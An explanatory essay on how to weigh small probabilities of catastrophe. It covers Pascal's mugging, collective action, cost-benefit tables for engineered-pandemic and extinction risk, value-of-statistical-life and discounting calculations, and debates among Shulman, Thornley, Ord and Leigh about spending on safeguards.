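Once Pascal has paid, the mugger warns him that every action carries some risk of destroying humanity. Driving to one shop takes Pascal past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally silly story in which the shop's calming blue packaging stops a future leader from making a rash decision. He hopes that such stories cancel out, but the mugger answers that they are unlikely to cancel exactly. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, he says, any remaining difference will matter more than which shop has better groceries.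 If Pascal thinks one route lowers the probability of destroying humanity by just 10⁻¹⁸, taking it saves a hundredth of a life in expectation.

### Judging the whole effort

Discounters who judge each contribution separately could undo a biological safeguard, just as Kosonen's operators let the asteroid hit. If each of the thousand employees ignored differences in probability below one in a million, and the job had any drawback, they would all leave. The safeguard would then fail, and the 1 in 11,800 reduction in annual risk would be lost.

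A discounter can reply that we should judge the policy, or the group's action as a whole. If it makes a difference above the cut-off, each member should do their part. This reply works best when someone chooses for the group. A legislature that requires DNA screening chooses the whole reduction in risk, and a company that decides whether to run a filter chooses its effect across all users. Neither has any reason to divide that effect among individual inspectors or engineers. The reply is also reasonable for employees in a programme already under way, provided that the programme needs roughly the work they do and their colleagues will do the rest.

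It works less well for someone whose partners may not cooperate. Suppose a safeguard is effective only if every major developer adopts it, and one of them is considering whether to go first. That company has to estimate the chance that all the others will follow before it credits itself with any of the 0.85 percentage points that universal adoption would achieve. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the company's adoption makes an expected difference of 8.5 × 10⁻⁶.

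A worthwhile group effort can also include contributions that add very little. If all five million asteroid operators fire, Earth has a 99.3% chance of survival, and each operator's average share of that chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the last operator's one-in-a-million chance of a hit matters only if everyone else misses, so that shot raises the chance of survival by about 7 × 10⁻⁹, a thirtieth of the average share. The shot is still worth firing because it saves about 54 lives in expectation. If it would certainly kill 100 bystanders, though, the operator should not fire, even though the average share is worth about 1,600 lives.

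Jobs raise the same issue. If the company would otherwise hire someone 90% as effective, an applicant who takes the job makes a difference of 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the figure in the table. This doesn't change the value of the programme as a whole, so knowing that value is little help to the applicant in deciding whether to join or do something else.

The mugger also can't rescue his argument by appealing to a group. A billion independent muggings, each with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving humanity, would together have a one-in-a-million chance. But they would cost £2 billion, so the price per expected life saved would be the same as for one pint. Grouping can raise a contribution above a cut-off, but it can't make a bad bargain worthwhile when costs and benefits grow in proportion.

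The warning about everyday actions is harder to answer, because everything people do, taken together, may well determine whether humanity survives. If the relevant whole were all human action, its probability of affecting survival would exceed any cut-off. But nobody has a reason to think that a general policy of avoiding diplomatic buildings, or of shopping where the packaging is blue, would lower the risk of extinction. By contrast, experts can say in advance whether screening DNA orders raises or lowers the risk, and roughly by how much. If a shopper changes route on a hunch that there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance it will help, almost all the value of the detour comes from the ten quadrillion future lives, and the detour isn't part of any group effort that would give the shopper a better reason to make it.

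## Cost-benefit sums with and without extinction

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the probability of a catastrophe and how many people that catastrophe would kill. A small reduction in the risk of extinction may save more lives than a large reduction in the risk of a lesser epidemic. We can compare the two by multiplying each reduction in probability by the catastrophe's death toll.

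The table does this for estimates from the earlier sections and for one more forecast from the 2022 tournament. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median probability of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years as 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts. The table spreads the tournament's forecasts evenly over the 78 years to 2100 and uses the smallest death toll that fits each question. The last column adds 160 trillion future people, the number in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, and assumes that humanity recovers fully from anything short of extinction.

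| Event and source | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year, people now alive | Expected lives lost a year, with future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, median forecast | 0.3% | 100,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Lone attacker's epidemic, with AI | 1% | 2.5 million | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Over 1% of humanity killed, superforecasters | 0.05% | 80 million | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Over 1% of humanity killed, biorisk experts | 0.13% | 80 million | 105,000 | 105,000 |
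| Over 10% of humanity killed, superforecasters | 0.01% | 800 million | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| Over 10% of humanity killed, biorisk experts | 0.04% | 800 million | 308,000 | 308,000 |
| Extinction, lowest pathogen-research estimate | 0.0000016% | 8 billion | 130 | 2.6 million |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00013% | 8 billion | 10,000 | 205 million |
| Extinction, biorisk experts | 0.013% | 8 billion | 1 million | 21 billion |

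The tournament rows overlap, because a pathogen that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of humanity. Once we remove the overlap, the superforecasters' answers imply at least 124,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. About 65% of these come from catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity without causing extinction, and 8% come from extinction. The experts' answers imply at least 1.3 million expected deaths a year, 79% of them from extinction.

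These comparisons are rough because the sources measure different things. Righetti's model covers only lone attackers, and its median toll of 14,000 is lower than the 25,000 in the table. The tournament's forecasts also include accidents and state programmes, and the true death tolls could be far above the minimum.

The experts' overall estimates are also hard to reconcile with their answers about particular routes to disaster. According to Williams, their median forecast for the number of biological attacks by 2050 that kill more than 100,000 people was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on the figure of a million deaths a year.

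### When extinction dominates

If the sum includes 160 trillion future people, every estimate of the expected lives lost to extinction is higher than every estimate for a catastrophe with survivors. Even the lowest extinction estimate, which assumes a risk of about 1 in 60 million a year, is 2.6 million lives a year, eight times the highest non-extinction estimate.

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the same reversal by comparing no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* explains that if only the present generation counts, the first step, from no catastrophe to 99%, is much larger than the second, from 99% to 100%, because it means 7.9 billion deaths rather than another 80 million. If all generations count equally, Parfit argues, the second step matters more, because the survivors could have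 had descendants.

Extinction can account for most of the expected loss even if the future population is not astronomically large. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 90 billion lives lost, fewer than the number of people who have lived so far. But if low birth rates mean that only 30 billion more people will ever be born, extinction accounts for about 30% of the expected loss.

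The last column also depends on the assumption that humanity recovers. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, which in turn depends on economic and social conditions. Some catastrophes short of extinction might therefore reduce the population for as long as humanity lasts.

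If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity and left every later generation a tenth smaller, 16 trillion fewer people would live in the future. On the superforecasters' figures, such catastrophes are 79 times as likely as extinction, so they would account for about eight times as much expected loss. The two expected losses would be equal if only an eighth of the fall in population were permanent. On the experts' figures, extinction would still account for five times as much expected loss as these catastrophes, even if the whole fall were permanent.

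### The value of a statistical life

To decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $800 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $8 million.

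Economists can ask people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a central figure of $11.8 million per statistical life, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. None of these figures is the price of a particular person's life. Hardly anyone would accept $8 million to die for certain, and most people could not pay that much to avoid it.

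Righetti uses a figure of about $8.75 million from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. If AI raises the expected toll of lone attackers from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year, the increase is worth

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

which Righetti rounds to $100 billion. This leaves out illness, lost schooling and damage to the economy. It also uses the medians of the simulations. The average increase, on the rough estimate given earlier, is about 52,000 deaths a year, which would be worth some $455 billion.

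Righetti values deaths all over the world at an American figure. Tseng, Chen and Hwang, in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), instead value a year of life at the world's average economic output per person, about $13,100. If each victim loses 32.5 years, the 12,000 deaths cost only about $5 billion. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that people may value a year of life at twice their output or more. Poorer people can pay less for safety, but it doesn't follow that their deaths matter less, so a government that cares about foreigners has a reason to use the same figure for everyone.

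Righetti compares the result with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An extra 12,000 deaths a year meets the first threshold, but $100 billion falls short of the second. If AI also helps people find new pathogens, Righetti puts the increase at about $440 billion, which meets both thresholds.

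The comparison with OpenAI's definition is awkward, however, because 12,000 is an expected number of deaths. In most years the actual toll would be zero, while a single epidemic of average size would kill 2.5 million people. Britain's National Risk Register avoids this problem by plotting likelihood and impact on separate axes. On Righetti's rough version of that chart, AI moves lone attackers into a more worrying category. In the main scenario, this is because AI makes an epidemic more likely, as the assumed death toll stays the same.

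Righetti concludes that this level of risk calls for action but not overreaction, since other public health problems also cause tens of thousands of deaths. The model for a proportionate response is the seatbelt, which made driving safer without a ban on cars.

### What a billion-dollar safeguard must achieve

It is often hard to estimate how much a safeguard lowers a risk. A break-even calculation avoids the problem by working out how much it would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. If a safeguard costs C dollars a year, a death costs v dollars and the catastrophe would kill D people, the safeguard breaks even when it lowers the annual probability by

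C / (v × D)

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and a death costs $8 million. To break even, the safeguard must save an expected 125 lives a year. For an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people, it must lower the annual probability by 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points. An annual risk of 1% would have to fall to 0.995%, a reduction of one part in 200.

A government might count only its own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so its proportional share of the 2.5 million deaths is about 103,000. The safeguard must then lower the probability by about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly an eighth of the 1% risk. The table gives the same calculation for other death tolls, using the median forecast of 0.3% for the smallest epidemic and the superforecasters' figures for the two largest catastrophes.

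| Deaths | Annual risk | Reduction needed, all deaths | Share of the risk | Reduction needed, US deaths only | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 800 | 42% | 1 in 33 | More than all of it |
| 2.5 million | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 825 | 12% |
| 800 million | 0.01% | 1 in 6.4 million | 0.15% | 1 in 264,000 | 3.7% |
| 8 billion | 0.00013% | 1 in 64 million | 1.2% | 1 in 2.6 million | 30% |

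If we count only American deaths, even eliminating the risk of the smallest epidemic would not save enough people to justify a safeguard this expensive. An international agreement to share the cost could change that. The two AI safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study do better in its severe scenario, where they lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people worldwide, that reduction is worth about $6.8 billion a year.

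In the bottom row, a reduction of 1 in 64 million is enough to justify spending $1 billion, even without counting future generations. Eight billion people would each pay 12.5 cents to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 64 million, the same rate as paying $800 to lower it by 1 in 10,000.

This method works only for small changes in risk. Multiplying $8 million by eight billion people gives $64 quadrillion, more than 500 times the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that, so it is not a meaningful price for preventing certain extinction.

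### The case for spending $400 billion

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2025) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even for a government that gives future generations no weight. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

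They propose a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the number of American lives saved in expectation is at least

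0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million

or about 181,500 with their rounding. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at once but receives the benefit only after ten years, and they reduce the benefit by 7% for each year of delay. That leaves $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. About 79% of the benefit, or $510 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

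These assumptions are meant to be conservative. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million, and the annual discount rate is 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The hardest assumption to defend is the size of the reduction. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit our evidence. That claim may be modest, but they give little evidence for it. Under their other conservative assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one-thirtieth of the total.

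In comments on a draft, Ord objected that the argument would fail in smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and, by Ord's estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would bring Britain about one twenty-fifth of the benefit. Thornley replied that the draft's assumptions were very conservative and that several countries could share the cost.

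Ord also pointed out that a government should assess each measure separately, because a package can pass on average while some of its parts fail. This matters for the draft, where about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for biological threats and $10 billion is for AI safety. Yet engineered pandemics account for only 3 of the 18 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley take from Ord. If the benefits followed the same proportions, the biological measures would be worth about $108 billion on the conservative assumptions, well below their cost, and $1.3 trillion on the more generous ones, far above it.

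In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley give another justification for the biological measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, about what the measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%, so the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them to justify their cost. That seems achievable, and the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

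Vaccines and disease monitoring, unlike a filter on an AI system, also protect against natural pathogens. Williams reports that superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and engineered ones a 0.8% chance. A general defence against pandemics could therefore save more than twice as many people as an estimate that counts only engineered pathogens would suggest.

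### Extinction in an economist's model

Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament, gives extinction a formal treatment in a lecture at the University of Tasmania, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). It starts from a standard measure of a society's welfare over time:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here cₜ is how much people consume at time t, and u(cₜ) is the wellbeing they get from it. The factor e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later wellbeing, at a rate set by ρ. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after it dies out. The integral adds up wellbeing from now on, and E takes the expected value, because nobody knows how long humanity will last.

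In an ordinary disaster, consumption falls and then recovers. Extinction permanently sets S to 0, so society loses all the wellbeing that would have followed. Leigh therefore argues that extinction differs from a recession or a war in kind as well as in size.

Leigh cites a 2025 analysis by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. Some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing, and the main version that considers only people's own interests justifies more than 8%. Leigh repeats Jones's comparison with COVID-19, when it made sense to spend around 4% of GDP to limit deaths. These results cover every way AI might end humanity, so they don't show that spending as much on biological safeguards alone would be justified.

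People may still spend too little on preventing extinction, because each country pays for its own precautions while everyone benefits. In the break-even table, this gap between national and global benefits is the difference between counting only American deaths and counting all deaths. Leigh also notes that politicians get little credit for prevention, since voters don't see the disasters it averts.

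Bioterrorism is one of Leigh's two main examples. In Leigh's model, the risk of extinction rises with dangerous capability, such as easier pathogen design, and falls with defensive capacity, such as vaccines and disease monitoring. Companies and governments profit from new capabilities but receive only part of the benefit of defences, so Leigh expects too much investment in capability and too little in defence. But the model gives no probability, so a government can't use it to work out how large the imbalance is.

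### Discounting the future

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit t years from now is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of the same benefit today. Discounting makes sense for money, because people can invest it and may be richer later. Discounting lives is harder to justify. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today.

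The discount rate largely determines whether future generations affect the result. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimates what people now alive would lose if everyone died tomorrow. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so they would lose about 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion years in total. The table applies several discount rates to that loss. It then adds later generations, assuming that the population would otherwise stay the same size for 1.6 million years.

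| Annual discount rate | Life-years lost by people now alive | Life-years lost by all generations | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 247 billion | 12 quadrillion | 49,000 |
| 1% | 210 billion | 760 billion | 3.6 |
| 3% | 156 billion | 253 billion | 1.6 |
| 5% | 121 billion | 152 billion | 1.3 |
| 7% | 97 billion | 109 billion | 1.1 |

At any of the usual discount rates, then, counting future people makes little difference. Someone who counts them but discounts at 3% values preventing extinction only 1.6 times as highly as someone who leaves them out. On the superforecasters' figures, this would raise extinction's share of the expected loss from 8% to about 13%. The astronomical totals appear only when the rate is very close to zero.

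Even without a discount rate, the future counts for less if other dangers might cut it short, as in Thorstad's calculation. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.1%.

Tseng and colleagues use a model of this kind, without a discount rate, to estimate the benefit of halving all human-made extinction risk for a century. For annual risks between about 0.07% and 1.5%, a range they take from experts' statements, this lengthens humanity's expected future by 35 to 49 years. The gain varies little with the size of the risk. If the annual risk is R, halving it for 100 years raises the chance of surviving the century by about 50R. Humanity would then expect to last another 1/R years, so the expected gain is about 50 years. This approximation is less accurate when the risk is high, and at the top of the range the gain is only 35 years.

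With a population of 8.4 billion, the gain is between 296 and 412 billion life-years, which is very large but tens of thousands of times smaller than the 12 quadrillion life-years in the table. Whether humanity could otherwise last 10,000 years or 1.6 million also makes almost no difference, because at these levels of risk it would probably die out much sooner.

### The moral weight of future people

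Discounting concerns when people live, which is a separate question from whether it is bad if someone never comes into existence. On the total view, or totalism, which Leigh finds more plausible, extinction destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction is terrible for the people it kills but no worse for those who are never born.

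Lewis takes the person-affecting view for the sake of argument and assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly. The expected loss in the first year is 0.01% of 247 billion life-years, or about 25 million life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, removing one-hundredth of that year's risk is worth about $25 billion.

The benefit shrinks over time, because people now alive grow older and die of other causes. If they have 32.5 years left on average, about 42% of them will be alive in an average year between now and 2100. On a strict person-affecting view, the superforecasters' figure for extinction therefore falls from 10,000 expected deaths a year to about 4,300, and the experts' from a million to about 430,000. The higher figures also include people born in the meantime.

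A precaution can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice for a donor. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts the cost of saving a life through global health charities at about $4,500. To match that, a $1 billion safeguard would have to lower the chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people by nine percentage points, which is far more than the entire risk of such an epidemic.

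The post estimates that preventing biological extinction costs about $1,000 per life, even if future people aren't counted. That would be less than the charities' cost per life, but it depends on finding cheap opportunities. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme, which removes 1% of the risk, would cost about $104,000 per life at Ord's risk of about 3%, and $31 million at the superforecasters' 0.01%. If preventing extinction were the programme's only benefit, a government that values a statistical life at $8 million would fund it on Ord's estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

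Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their policies on the total view, because many voters don't accept it and it could justify heavy sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Ord replied that people can care about future generations and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. He also thinks advocates may try to persuade the public to care more.

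Shulman and Thornley agree that advocates may do this, and suggest measuring how much people would pay to benefit future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures that mainly benefit people not yet born, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. This gives future people some weight in the calculation, but that weight depends on what present people would pay and doesn't automatically grow with the number of possible future lives.
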